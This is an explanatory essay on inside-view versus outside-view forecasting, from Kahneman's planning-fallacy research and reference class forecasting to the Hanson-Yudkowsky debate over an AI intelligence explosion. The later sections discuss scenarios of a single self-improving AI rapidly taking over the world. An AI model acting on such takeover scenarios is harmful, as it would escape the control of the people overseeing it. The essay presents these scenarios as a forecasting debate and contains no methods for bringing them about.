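# Inside-view reasoning and the distrust of reference classes among rationalist forecasters of AI

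## Inside view, outside view and the evidence for each

Forecasters can predict an event from its own details, such as the plan, the people involved and the causes at work. Psychologists call this the inside view. The outside view, in its original sense, means setting those details aside and basing the prediction on how a set of similar past cases (a reference class) turned out. This is also called reference class forecasting. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred within the class.

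People who try to predict the course of artificial intelligence disagree about which of these methods to use, and the "rationalist" community has argued over the choice for most of two decades. That community formed around Overcoming Bias, a blog on which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote from 2006, and LessWrong, a forum that grew out of it in 2009. Readers of these sites study the systematic errors that psychologists have found in human judgment and try to correct for them by putting numerical probabilities on their beliefs, betting on them and tracking their accuracy. Rationalist-trained forecasters are people who picked up those habits there, whether they now work on AI, write about it or compete in forecasting tournaments.

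Rationalist forecasters first advocated the outside view, but many later distrusted it for AI because they thought nothing in the past resembled AI closely enough. Whether that distrust was reasonable depends a good deal on what the original evidence for reference classes was and what kind of prediction it covered.

### The curriculum committee

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew the distinction in 1979 by separating "singular" information, about the task at hand, from "distributional" information, about how long similar tasks took. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo applied it to decisions in organisations in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). They argued that people tend to treat each problem as unique, and so anchor their forecasts on plans and scenarios and neglect the statistics of past cases. They illustrated this with an anecdote from Kahneman's own life, which Yudkowsky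 quoted at length in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* (2007).

In 1976 Kahneman was working with a team on a high-school curriculum in judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down privately how many months they needed to produce a complete draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum development, Seymour Fox, to recall other teams that had built a curriculum from nothing and to picture them at the same stage. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished. He could not think of any among the rest that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. When Kahneman asked how the present team compared, Fox rated it slightly below average.

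Fox's own written estimate, made minutes earlier, had been as optimistic as everyone else's. He knew the statistics but had not connected them with the question. The team heard the figures, argued for a few minutes and carried on. The book took eight more years to finish. By then the ministry had lost interest, and it never used the book.

The story of Fox's forecast is a single case that rests on one man's memory, and Kahneman does not claim it is more than that. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, an excerpt from his later book on judgment, he calls the forecast's accuracy a fluke that should not count in the method's favour. He argues for the outside view on general grounds. The team had extrapolated from the two chapters it had already written, which were easier than the rest and were written when commitment was at its peak. It had not allowed for the divorces, illnesses and quarrels with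 bureaucracies that followed. Each mishap was too improbable to plan for, but the chance that some mishap would occur was high. The record of earlier teams already includes the effects of such mishaps, so a forecaster who uses it does not need to imagine them one by one.

Kahneman qualifies his account in two ways that matter for the later debate. First, he treats the base rate as a starting point to be adjusted. To guess the height of a woman in New York, one begins with the average for women in the city, then adjusts on learning that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team. Second, he promises only that the outside view will show "where the ballpark is", and only if the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly.

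### Experiments on the planning fallacy

Kahneman and Tversky called the committee's error the planning fallacy, the confident belief that one's own project will go to plan despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) tested it in five studies of Canadian students.

In one study, 37 psychology students close to finishing an honours thesis each gave a best estimate of their submission date, a date if everything went as well as possible, and a date if everything went as badly as possible. Among the 33 who finished within the study period, the average best estimate was 33.9 days and the average actual time was 55.5. Fewer than a third of the students met their best estimate, and fewer than half met even their worst-case date. Although most of these inside-view estimates were too early, they roughly matched the order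 in which the students finished, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

A second study found the same underestimation in everyday chores and coursework, where jobs that students expected to take five or six days took nine to eleven. Telling the students that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference. In a third, Buehler and colleagues recorded 78 students thinking aloud as they made a prediction. Of the thoughts they voiced, 71% were plans for the task, 3% were about what might go wrong, and 7% were about their own past experience, good or bad.

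The fourth study comes closest to testing the outside view itself. The researchers gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, with a deadline of one or two weeks, and split them into three groups. Students in the control group only predicted when they would finish. Before predicting, students in the second group recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such assignments. Students in the third group recalled the same thing, then worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they followed their usual pattern and described a plausible way that could happen.

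| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Average miss in either direction | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 days | 29% |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 days | 38% |
| Recalled and connected them to the task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 days | 60% |

Remembering their record had almost no effect on students' predictions unless they were also made to connect it to the task. Students who made that connection were no longer too optimistic overall. They finished early as often as late, while the other students mostly finished late. But their predictions were no more accurate, because the typical miss stayed the same size (fourth column).

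The students reported that they typically finished about one day before a deadline. On this task they finished roughly three days early when they had one week and five days early when they had two. A forecast copied straight from their personal base rate would have been, in the researchers' words, "far too pessimistic", which popular retellings leave out. The students correctly expected this assignment to go better than their history implied, but misjudged how much better.

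Most readers of Overcoming Bias met this research through Yudkowsky's post *Planning Fallacy* (2007), which drew on later work by the same group. In one experiment students gave dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing a project; 13%, 19% and 45% of them had finished by those dates. In another, the researchers asked some students to describe in detail where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. That group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A group that had simply given a date expected to finish four days before. Both finished three days before, on average, so the extra detail had bought only extra optimism. And in a cross-cultural study, Japanese students expected to complete an essay ten days before it was due, completed it one day before, and said when asked that one day before was when they usually completed such work. (Published accounts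 disagree on the essay figures.)

The essay study is the clearest support for base rates in this literature, because past outcomes matched the new one exactly. The Christmas experiment shows that planning in more detail makes a forecast worse, but it doesn't show whether consulting a reference class would have improved it.

Rebecca Friesdorf, a doctoral student of Buehler's, took up that question much later in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future* (2020). She had participants recall how late they had finished earlier projects, relative to their own predictions, and use that record to forecast a current one. The procedure reduced optimism in three of four studies, which had 1,425 participants in total. In two earlier studies, she had found that people who merely knew they tended to run late were no less optimistic about the next project.

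### Reference classes for railways and dams

The strongest practical case for the method comes from construction, where the Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned Kahneman and Tversky's idea into a procedure. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, sets out its steps. Planners identify a class of completed projects that is large enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable. They establish the distribution of outcomes in that class, such as how far each project's final cost exceeded its estimate. Then they place the new project in the distribution and correct its budget, without having to predict what specifically will go wrong. For example, a ministry that accepts a one-in-five risk of overspending raises the estimate by the overrun that only a fifth of past projects exceeded.

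Cost overruns are large and vary widely by type of project. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 papers, cite average overruns of 40% for rail, 73% for information technology, 96% for dams and 157% for the Olympic Games. Britain made reference class forecasting compulsory for large publicly funded projects in 2003. According to Flyvbjerg, the first schemes planners applied it to included the Edinburgh tram and London's £15 billion Crossrail line.

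Park used 107 major projects to test whether the mandate had worked. The average British overrun fell from 38% before the change to 5% after it. British projects came in within budget more often than planners intended, while projects in the United States, which had not adopted the method, did so less often. This is better evidence than most in the field because it uses real forecasts of unfinished projects, whereas earlier studies had mostly re-forecast projects whose outcome was already known. One weakness is that Park had to take the "before" figure from a Treasury review, because the government no longer held records for the older projects. Another is that the method works by enlarging budgets, and managers tend to spend contingency money, which would make a generous forecast come true.

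Reference classes mostly outperform other forecasting techniques in direct comparisons, but there are exceptions. Cantarelli and colleagues describe research on building projects in which reference classes gave the best early cost forecasts, while simple regression did better after the design stage. In Iceland, a researcher found no clear reason to switch to reference classes because existing estimates were already fairly accurate. The method helps most when planners know little about the particular project and have consistently erred in the same direction on similar ones.

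Peter Love and other critics also object in principle to statistical corrections. They attribute overruns to complexity, uncertainty and error more than to systematic optimism, and point out that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic. In their view, a statistical correction adjusts the estimate without examining why projects overrun. Cantarelli and colleagues describe the science as "far from settled". The objection may not matter much to a rail planner, since a correction that works is useful whatever the cause. It matters more to someone who wants to know whether a new kind of project will behave like the old ones, because only an account of the causes could tell them.

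### Training forecasters to use comparison classes

Thesis deadlines and dam projects involve plans that people can be too optimistic about. Political events are a different kind of target, and the main evidence on forecasting them comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. Between 2011 and 2015 it competed in a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, in which thousands of volunteers assigned probabilities to questions such as whether a government would fall by a given date. The organisers used the Brier score, on which lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), averaged over many forecasts.

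The project randomly assigned some volunteers to a training course that taught them, among other things, to look for comparison classes, its term for reference classes. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) reported in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* that the course, which took less than an hour, improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over an untrained control group in each of the four years. That gain is modest, but it took little time to produce and persisted for months after the training. Because the course also covered averaging, updating on news and several common biases, the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from comparison classes.

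Tetlock turned the lesson into practical advice in *Superforecasting* (2015), written with the journalist Dan Gardner. The title refers to the top-ranked volunteers, whom the project called superforecasters. In one example, the book describes a family in detail, including the parents' jobs, their small house, their five-year-old son and the grandmother who lives with them, and asks how likely they are to own a pet. Most people start from the details of the family. A superforecaster starts from the share of American households that own pets, about 62%, and only then adjusts for details such as the son and the small house. The order matters because people adjust too little from their starting point, so they need a sensible one. This is Kahneman's anchor and adjustment again, with the inside view as the second step.

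### One case, many classes

All of this advice assumes that the forecaster knows which class to consult. Philosophers of probability have known since the nineteenth century that choosing the class is a serious difficulty, which they call the reference class problem.

In *The Logic of Chance*, John Venn, the English logician known for Venn diagrams, gave an example with figures he admitted were fanciful. Nine out of ten Englishmen who go to live in Madeira suffer for it, but nine out of ten people with tuberculosis who go to live there benefit. Should John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, go? His chance of doing well is at most 10% based on the figure for Englishmen, and 90% based on the figure for people with tuberculosis. Both statistics are correct, and he belongs to both classes.

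The two statistics do not determine how consumptive Englishmen fare in Madeira. Suppose living there harms 900 of 1,000 English residents and benefits 90 of 100 consumptive residents of all nations, and that ten people belong to both groups. All ten could be among the 90 consumptives who benefit, since 100 English residents escape harm and could include these ten. All ten could also be among the 900 harmed English residents, in which case they are the ten consumptives who fail to benefit. The success rate for people like John Smith could therefore be anything from 0 to 100%. To narrow that range, he would need either records of consumptive Englishmen or some idea of why the climate helps one group and hurts the other.

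Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher who held that probabilities are frequencies, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The rule is sensible but limited. Narrowing the class makes its members more like the case in hand but leaves fewer of them, and the narrowest possible class contains only the case itself and has no record. The rule also doesn't settle which class to use when two overlap and neither lies inside the other, as with Smith. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that any theory of probability with enough content to guide belief faces some version of the problem, even if it doesn't equate probability with frequency. His reason was that a probability is always relative to some description of the case. He proposed treating conditional probabilities, such as the chance of recovery given that one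 is English, as the basic notion. This makes the theory neater, but a forecaster still has to decide what to condition on.

In a 2023 interview that the blog Conversable Economist excerpted, Kahneman recommended looking at several reference classes. To predict a film's success, for example, a forecaster might look at the director's earlier films and at other films of the same genre. If the classes agree, the forecaster is probably more or less right, and if they disagree, "you need to do some more thinking". The curriculum committee had an obvious class, and Flyvbjerg could check empirically whether one country's rail projects resembled another's. When the candidate classes disagree by a large factor and there are few past cases to check against, the forecast depends mostly on that further thinking.

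### The rationalists' first position

Yudkowsky raised none of these doubts in the community's first statement on the subject, *Planning Fallacy*, which he published on Overcoming Bias on 17 September 2007. He followed it the same day with Kahneman's story. *Planning Fallacy* presents the outside view as a known cure for a known bias, which is rare in the psychology of judgment. It recommends asking how long broadly similar projects took, "without considering any of the special properties of this project", or, better still, asking an experienced outsider. Yudkowsky warns that the answer will sound hideously long and seem to ignore every reason why this project is different, but he says that it is true and that planners should accept it.

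That is stronger than anything in Kahneman, who would have adjusted the number, and stronger than the experiments supported. Students in the 1994 study would have overestimated their completion times if they had followed this advice. In the fifth study, Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when other students would finish. The observers relied more on past experience, and they predicted later finishes than actually occurred. The advice may still have been good for people who habitually miss deadlines, since correcting too much does less harm than not correcting at all.

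Hanson used a 1,500-piece jigsaw puzzle to teach the same habit, in a post preserved in the LessWrong wiki entry *Inside/Outside View*. Several times he felt sure he had tried every piece in every place, and was tempted to conclude that many pieces were missing. He rejected that conclusion because people often overlook a piece, while few boxes are missing many. One piece turned out to be missing. He had learned the same lesson when he first wrote computer programs and suspected the compiler of causing errors that were nearly always his own.

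LessWrong writers took the lesson well beyond deadlines, linking to *Planning Fallacy* in posts on procrastination, charity, research agendas and, in 2025, the scenario *AI 2027*. Over the years, many of them also stretched the term "outside view" to cover other ideas, such as giving weight to the opinions of people who disagree.

Yudkowsky had attached two conditions to his advice from the start. It applied to someone "doing something broadly similar to a reference class of previous projects", and it would not work for messes on the scale of Denver's airport, which had opened 16 months late and $2 billion over budget. He was probably too cautious about Denver. The British Treasury had already required reference classes for large public works for four years, and the later record suggests that they helped. The similarity condition lasted, and within a year he was using it against Hanson when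 they argued over whether the history of economic growth could predict anything about machines more intelligent than people.

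## Hanson and Yudkowsky on forecasting an intelligence explosion from past growth

Yudkowsky had insisted on similarity well before he wrote *Planning Fallacy*, with AI in mind. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a smarter successor, which could build a smarter one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky took the idea seriously. No one had ever seen one, and Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether past events could help predict it.

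### The 2005 exchange

Hanson and Yudkowsky took up the question in October 2005 on extropy-chat, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical future technology. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) wrote that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive. He said that an outside view needs data that are nearly independent and identically distributed, meaning that each past case is a separate result of the same process, like repeated rolls of one die. He argued that nothing in the past resembled AI that closely, and that looser comparisons were only analogies, which people tend to choose after deciding what they want to conclude. He thought that anyone who tried to put a date on AI was "just... plain... screwed".

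Hanson answered that Kahneman and Lovallo had never asked for such data, and proposed a reference class of events that someone had predicted while saying that nothing else was like them. The class would include Yudkowsky's claim about AI. A researcher could collect such predictions, count how many came true and how long they took, and then refine the estimate using their other features.

Yudkowsky replied that forecasters should not construct their own reference classes. Seymour Fox had not needed to construct one for the Israeli curriculum, because other curriculum teams were the obvious comparison. Yudkowsky argued that someone who makes up a class after framing the question will choose one that favours the answer they expect. He asked why they should not use all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. No one had compiled a list of "unprecedented"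 predictions, so a researcher would have to rely on memory and would recall successes or failures depending on the thesis. To Yudkowsky, an outside view meant looking up what happened the last dozen times someone tried nearly the same thing. He declined to say what made a class obvious, because he thought a list of criteria would give people more ways to cheat.

Later that day in the same thread, Hanson (2005) quoted Kahneman and Lovallo's warning about treating problems as unique. He added that one can do statistics on any set of cases, and that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement, just as simple linear formulas often beat expert intuition. The comparison makes his proposal look stronger than it is, because linear formulas beat experts on tasks such as predicting students' grades, where researchers have many past cases with known outcomes. Yudkowsky's position had a different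 weakness, because if a class has to be obvious and nobody may ask what that means, two people who disagree about a class have no way to settle it.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson already had a better reference class than the one he improvised. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a short online announcement, he had suggested that the world economy, which then doubled every 15 years, might switch within about 50 years to a doubling time of between one month and four years. He gave his reasoning in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), a paper he revised several times.

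Hanson started from estimates of total world output that the economic historian Brad De Long had derived from population figures, on the assumption that until recently most people lived near subsistence. He replaced the oldest figures with newer ones based on genetics, which extended the series back two million years and gave him 54 data points. He proposed that output had grown exponentially at a steady rate for long periods, separated by rare jumps to a much faster rate.

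Hanson called the periods growth modes and fitted them to the data in two ways. In the simpler model, total output is a sum of exponentials. The slow ones start out larger, and each faster one eventually overtakes them. This model needed an extra mode with a doubling time of 58 years, which he found hard to connect with anything in history. He suspected it appeared only because the industrial revolution had been too gradual for a simple sum to describe. His second model, which he preferred, combined an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* by the formula (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*), with *a* fitted to the data. When *a* is 1, this is a plain sum. A larger value makes the switch more sudden, and a value near 0 makes it very gradual.

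Hanson added an earlier growth mode to both models, based on the largest animal brains, which had doubled in size about every 34 million years since animals became common. He noted that brain size was not directly comparable with economic output. The table omits the unexplained 58-year mode.

| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Speed-up | Doubling time, preferred model | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
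| Animal brains | 34 million years | | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 148-fold | 224,000 years | 152-fold |
| Farming | 860 years | 267-fold | 909 years | 246-fold |
| Industry | 15 years | 57-fold | 6.3 years | 144-fold |

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that the next jump would be about as large as one of the earlier ones. He concluded that the economy might double in as little as two weeks. This figure comes from the preferred model, which starts from a doubling time of 6.3 years. Dividing that by 246, 152 and 144 gives 1.3, 2.2 and 2.3 weeks, which matches the figures in his paper apart from a small rounding difference. In the simple model, dividing 15 years by 267, 148 and 57 gives longer doubling times of 20, 37 and 96 days.

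The doubling time of 6.3 years is much shorter than the actual economy's 15 or so because the preferred model treats the industrial revolution as still under way. In that model, the new mode does not overtake the old one until 2020, and growth keeps accelerating after that. At the crossover, the total growth rate is the average of the old and new rates, so output should have been doubling about every 12.5 years around 2020. World output actually grew by 3 to 4% a year in the 2010s, which doubles it in roughly 20 years. Hanson's shortest figures therefore depended on a speed-up that did not come. Starting from 15 years, his method gives a doubling time of between three weeks and three months, which would still be extraordinary.

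The preferred model had also done worse than the simple sum in Hanson's own check. When he fitted the models only to data up to 1900, the simple sum implied 35-fold growth in output over the twentieth century, and the preferred model implied 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the industrial crossover in about 2060. Output actually grew 37-fold. Hanson concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than his estimates of growth rates.

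By 2008 Hanson was predicting a doubling time of "a week to a month". *Economics Of The Singularity*, his article for engineers in IEEE Spectrum, based this on growth speeding up between 60-fold and 250-fold in an economy that doubles every 15 years. Dividing 15 years by those factors again gives three weeks to three months. Dividing the older starting point of 6.3 years gives nine to 38 days, which is close to his prediction, so he probably used that figure without saying so.

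Hanson estimated when the next jump in growth would come by counting doublings in earlier periods of growth. The hunting economy had doubled nine times and the farming economy seven times. The industrial economy had already doubled ten times, so by that comparison a new jump would be overdue. Brains had doubled 16 times, and if the industrial economy did the same, the jump would come around 2075. In the earlier paper, different models and comparisons had given dates from 1963 to 2162.

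These forecasts rest on three jumps, one of which compares brain size with economic output, and on rough guesses about prehistory. In a later discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, one contributor who had modelled such data himself doubted that elaborate mathematics was more informative than verbal argument, because the data were so bad. Hanson did not claim much precision either. He wrote that it would be foolish to expect all the patterns to continue or to ignore them. The magazine's version opened with him expecting a change more dramatic than the industrial revolution, which he later said was a bit too bold. His last draft had said only that such a change "may" come and might be just as dramatic.

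Hanson also explained why machine intelligence could cause the jump. Wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a substitute for human labour would affect the whole economy. People could make machine workers far faster than they can raise and train children, and the cost of these workers would fall as quickly as the cost of computing. He thought the most likely route was emulation, a detailed computer copy of a particular human brain. His forecast needed this inside-view reasoning because nobody can tell from the growth record alone what the next jump will be or whether it will involve AI.

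In June 2008, Hanson used the record of past growth in *Outside View of Singularity* to predict who would benefit from the next transition. He argued that the early adopters of each new mode of growth had gained less of an advantage over everyone else than those of the mode before. Britain started the industrial revolution, for example, but the rest of Western Europe soon shared in it. He attributed the shrinking advantage partly to better information sharing and more interdependent economies. If the pattern held, an AI in someone's basement would not take over the world within weeks. He closed by telling readers to expect excuses for why this case was an exception. Yudkowsky said the remark annoyed him enough to write a parable in reply.

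### The weak inside view

Hanson once suggested checking whether Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence fitted past growth rates. In "The Weak Inside View", a November 2008 post that later became a chapter of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Yudkowsky wrote that it had never occurred to him that the theory should produce numbers at all.

Yudkowsky thought that if every part of a problem is precisely predictable, as with the path of the first moon rocket, a forecaster can calculate a result that no one has ever seen. He called this the strong inside view. If the problem is one of many with similar causes, and people tend to be optimistic about it, the outside view does better, as he had argued in *Planning Fallacy*. But when something is new and the causes themselves have changed, he thought the outside view failed too, because people end up arguing about which past cases are similar.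 The best anyone can do then is the weak inside view, which means thinking through the causes and drawing loose, qualitative conclusions only where the arguments fall heavily on one side. For example, he was willing to say that progress would speed up, but not that the doubling time would halve.

Yudkowsky's underlying rule was not to extend a pattern past a change in whatever produces it. His main example was Moore's Law, the observation that computing power doubles about every 18 months. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had extended that curve well past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Yudkowsky did not object to extending it from 2008 to 2015. But human engineers, all thinking at the same speed, had produced the curve. If better-designed minds took over and ran a million times faster, he said, he would be "downright indignant" to see them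 make slower progress than people had.

He wondered which method had been right when the two conflicted in the past, and could not think of a case. That is a serious gap, because the weak inside view had no record at all, partly because Yudkowsky reserved it for events without precedent, while the outside view at least had evidence from the student experiments and the railway budgets. Hanson was less committed to his curve than the post implied. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series of growth modes broke down, Hanson put the chance at between a quarter and a half.

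One commenter objected that engineers already relied on computers to design and check each new generation of chips, and that this help had only kept the doubling time steady because each generation was harder to design than the last. The commenter concluded that forecasters had no better guide than the graph, and added that companies that had bet against it had done badly. Yudkowsky replied that on Kurzweil's graph, minds a million times faster than ours would have ten million years to think in each decade, yet would improve their computers only a hundredfold, just as human engineers do. He found this absurd, but admitted he didn't know how to argue further with someone who was content to extend the line.

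Another commenter complained that a prediction without a date can never fail, since its author can always say the event has not happened yet. Yudkowsky asked whether he should pretend to know when AI would start to improve itself. A third reader pointed out that someone who expects this next year should behave very differently from someone who expects it in 2100. Yudkowsky had made AI his life's work and considered it a threat to human survival, so he must have been acting on some estimate of when it would come, even if he was unwilling to state it.

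He returned to the chip designers a few weeks later in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), where he distinguished engineers who use computers from engineers who run on them. Suppose Intel received chips from six doublings in the future, 64 times as fast as today's. Human engineers would get some benefit, but engineers who were computer programs would do everything 64 times faster. If computing speed doubles with every 18 months of work, such engineers would need 18 months for the first doubling, nine for the second and four and a half for the third, and would get through infinitely many doublings in three years. In a continuous version, the engineers have done *y* units of work by time *t* and work at speed *e*^*y*. Then d*y*/d*t* = *e*^*y*, and the solution, *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), becomes infinite at the finite time *C*.

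Yudkowsky didn't think the infinity was possible, because physics limits computation, and he accepted that slow experiments or manufacturing could hold the engineers back. He meant the model only to show how much a growth curve can change when researchers' output increases their own speed. Hanson objected that it left out almost everything in a normal growth model, including diminishing returns. He wrote that many parts of an economy speed each other up, yet the total usually still grows at a steady exponential rate.

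### The 2008 debate over a sudden takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008 about what they called "foom", the possibility that an AI would improve itself very quickly. Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, but they disagreed about whether a single program could go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

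Hanson opened with the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson argued that if any small group could improve itself into dominance, it was this one. But the tools never made Engelbart's team radically productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community, as well as a few key insights. Yudkowsky found the comparison with a self-improving AI "flabbergasting", because Engelbart's tools had sped up his own work too little for the gains to compound.

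Hanson also denied that he was merely drawing analogies. He argued that any useful comparison picks out the relevant features, just as someone working out the cost of carrying a hammer considers its volume and mass but ignores its texture. He took his features from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them. Yudkowsky replied that calling human brains, farming, industry and AI all "singularities" nearly assumed the conclusion. He argued that grouping these events together already depended on a view about causes, so Hanson had started from a weak inside view of his own.

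This is a fair point about any reference class that a forecaster has to construct. But Hanson had also tested Yudkowsky's causal theory against history, which Yudkowsky had not done. Yudkowsky held that progress had sped up on the rare occasions when an innovation improved the process of innovation itself, as sex did in evolution and science did in human history. If so, Hanson wrote, the largest accelerations should coincide with such innovations, and they don't. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve farming. Yudkowsky protested that Hanson was reading too much into his account. Hanson then asked why anyone should worry about a future change of this kind if such changes had not caused past accelerations. That was his best argument in the debate, because a causal theory that fails to explain known cases gives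 forecasters little reason to override a trend.

By December Hanson thought the dispute came down to how much an AI's abilities depend on its basic design, and how much on the knowledge that it and its makers accumulate. If knowledge matters most and developers share it, he argued, the whole industry might grow very fast without any one project racing ahead. Twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it a millionfold, and he thought a takeover would need far more. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was treating minds as black boxes that got cheaper but never better. He pointed out that although a chimpanzee's brain is a quarter the size of a human's, four chimpanzees together do not match the abilities of one human.

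Both men were wrong about how developers would build AI. Hanson expected brain emulation to come first, and called it "pure fantasy" to think that raw data and the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Yudkowsky recalled that when someone asked whether he used neural networks, he answered, "I think emphatically not", and he argued that researchers needed to understand intelligence before they built it. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks trained on enormous quantities of data, and their developers only partly understand how they work. Both mistakes were about mechanism, which inside-view reasoning is supposed to get right. Hanson has done better so far on whether a single project would race ahead of the rest, since several companies with similar methods have stayed fairly close together. But Yudkowsky's claim was about machines that do AI research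 themselves, and in 2026 forecasters were still working out how much AI had begun to speed up that research.

### The outside view and the Lucas critique

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated his case in terms closer to Hanson's. He wrote that the question was how much intelligence a machine gains when it invests its intelligence in improving itself. He compared this to the number of neutrons that each neutron in a nuclear pile produces. If the number is below one, the reaction dies out, and AI progress fizzles. If it is slightly above one, growth is steady, which Yudkowsky took to be roughly Hanson's view. If it is far above one, there is an explosion.

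In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, the neutron multiplication factor was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. The growth was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the factor had reached 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Enrico Fermi kept the reactor safe because he understood uranium atoms. Someone who assumed that the past trend in neutron output would continue might have caused a disaster. By Yudkowsky's own scheme, though, this is a success for the strong inside view, because Fermi had calculated which layer of uranium would start the reaction. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody understands intelligence that well.

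Yudkowsky then listed growth curves from history that pointed in different directions. Computing power had grown exponentially. Human ancestors had become much more intelligent without needing exponentially longer periods of evolution. The number of scientific papers had grown exponentially, but he suspected that the real rate of progress in many fields had stayed about constant. Debaters could choose whichever curve suited them, which he called "reference class tennis". He did not think it would help to count how often each type of curve occurred, because AI's curve would not be drawn at random from past ones. All the curves were real, and he wanted a causal model that would explain them all.

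To justify looking for causes beneath a trend, Yudkowsky borrowed an argument from macroeconomics. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship known as the Phillips curve. The US Federal Reserve tried to use this relationship to reduce unemployment by tolerating more inflation, but employers and workers came to expect the inflation and adjusted to it. The curve shifted, and by the 1970s the country had both high inflation and high unemployment. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that the curve had held only under the old policy. His argument, now called the Lucas critique, was that to predict the effect of a new policy, economists had to model the things that would stay the same when policy changed, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

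Yudkowsky thought that extending Moore's Law past the arrival of superhuman engineers repeated the same mistake. He wrote a short dialogue in which one speaker defends the trend, arguing that people can count the transistors on a chip but can't measure the "difficulty" of designing one, and that a different set of invented quantities would give a different forecast. The other speaker imagines minds a million times faster than ours, which would experience as many years in about 21 hours as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing, and asks whether they would really need another year and a half to produce the next generation of chips.

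The Lucas critique is a strong argument against extending Moore's Law. Hanson's growth modes are harder to dismiss because his series already includes changes of cause. Farming and industry grew for different reasons, yet each arrived with a large jump in the growth rate. Yudkowsky's best reply is that all known technological progress has come from human brains of essentially the same design. Only the jump from animal brains to hunting includes a change in the minds themselves, and for that jump Hanson had to compare brain size with output. His series therefore contains very little evidence about how a change in minds affects growth, which matters most here. But the Lucas critique only gives a reason to distrust the old curve, and Yudkowsky left finding a new one as an open problem.

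### Their later positions

Neither man has changed his view much. They repeated the debate in person in 2011, and in October 2022 Hanson restated his growth modes in *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*. He remained sceptical of scenarios that depend on a sudden leap in one particular technology, but he thought the overall rate of innovation had jumped at least four times and could jump again. He now described the first jump as the start of natural selection. In 2008 his list had begun with animal brains, while Yudkowsky had called the first self-copying molecule the first great break in history. *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, his list of interviews, includes one from August 2023 titled "AIs will be our kids, not our killers".

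Yudkowsky became far more pessimistic about the outcome and still would not predict when it would come. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The book does not predict when this would happen.

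## The charge of reference class tennis

Yudkowsky seems to have coined the phrase "reference class tennis" in a LessWrong comment in November 2009, several years before he used it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. It caught on that winter, when users of the site argued about whether the past gave them any reason to expect a technological singularity, which Yudkowsky usually took to mean an intelligence explosion. The complaint behind the phrase is a little older.

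### Plato and the candle

In June 2008, Yudkowsky replied to Hanson with a parable in dialogue form, *The Outside View's Domain*. It reworks a passage in which Plato has Socrates argue that sleep and waking come from each other, that life and death must do the same, and that souls therefore exist somewhere after death. Yudkowsky's Plato also knows the research on the planning fallacy. Whenever his opponent, Phaecrinon, mentions a difference between dying and falling asleep, Plato compares him to a software manager who thinks his project is special because his programmers are better. Phaecrinon asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns down and does not relight. Plato replies that life is self-evidently a cyclical process, and that if people could argue about the reference class, every manager would pick the class of projects delivered on time.

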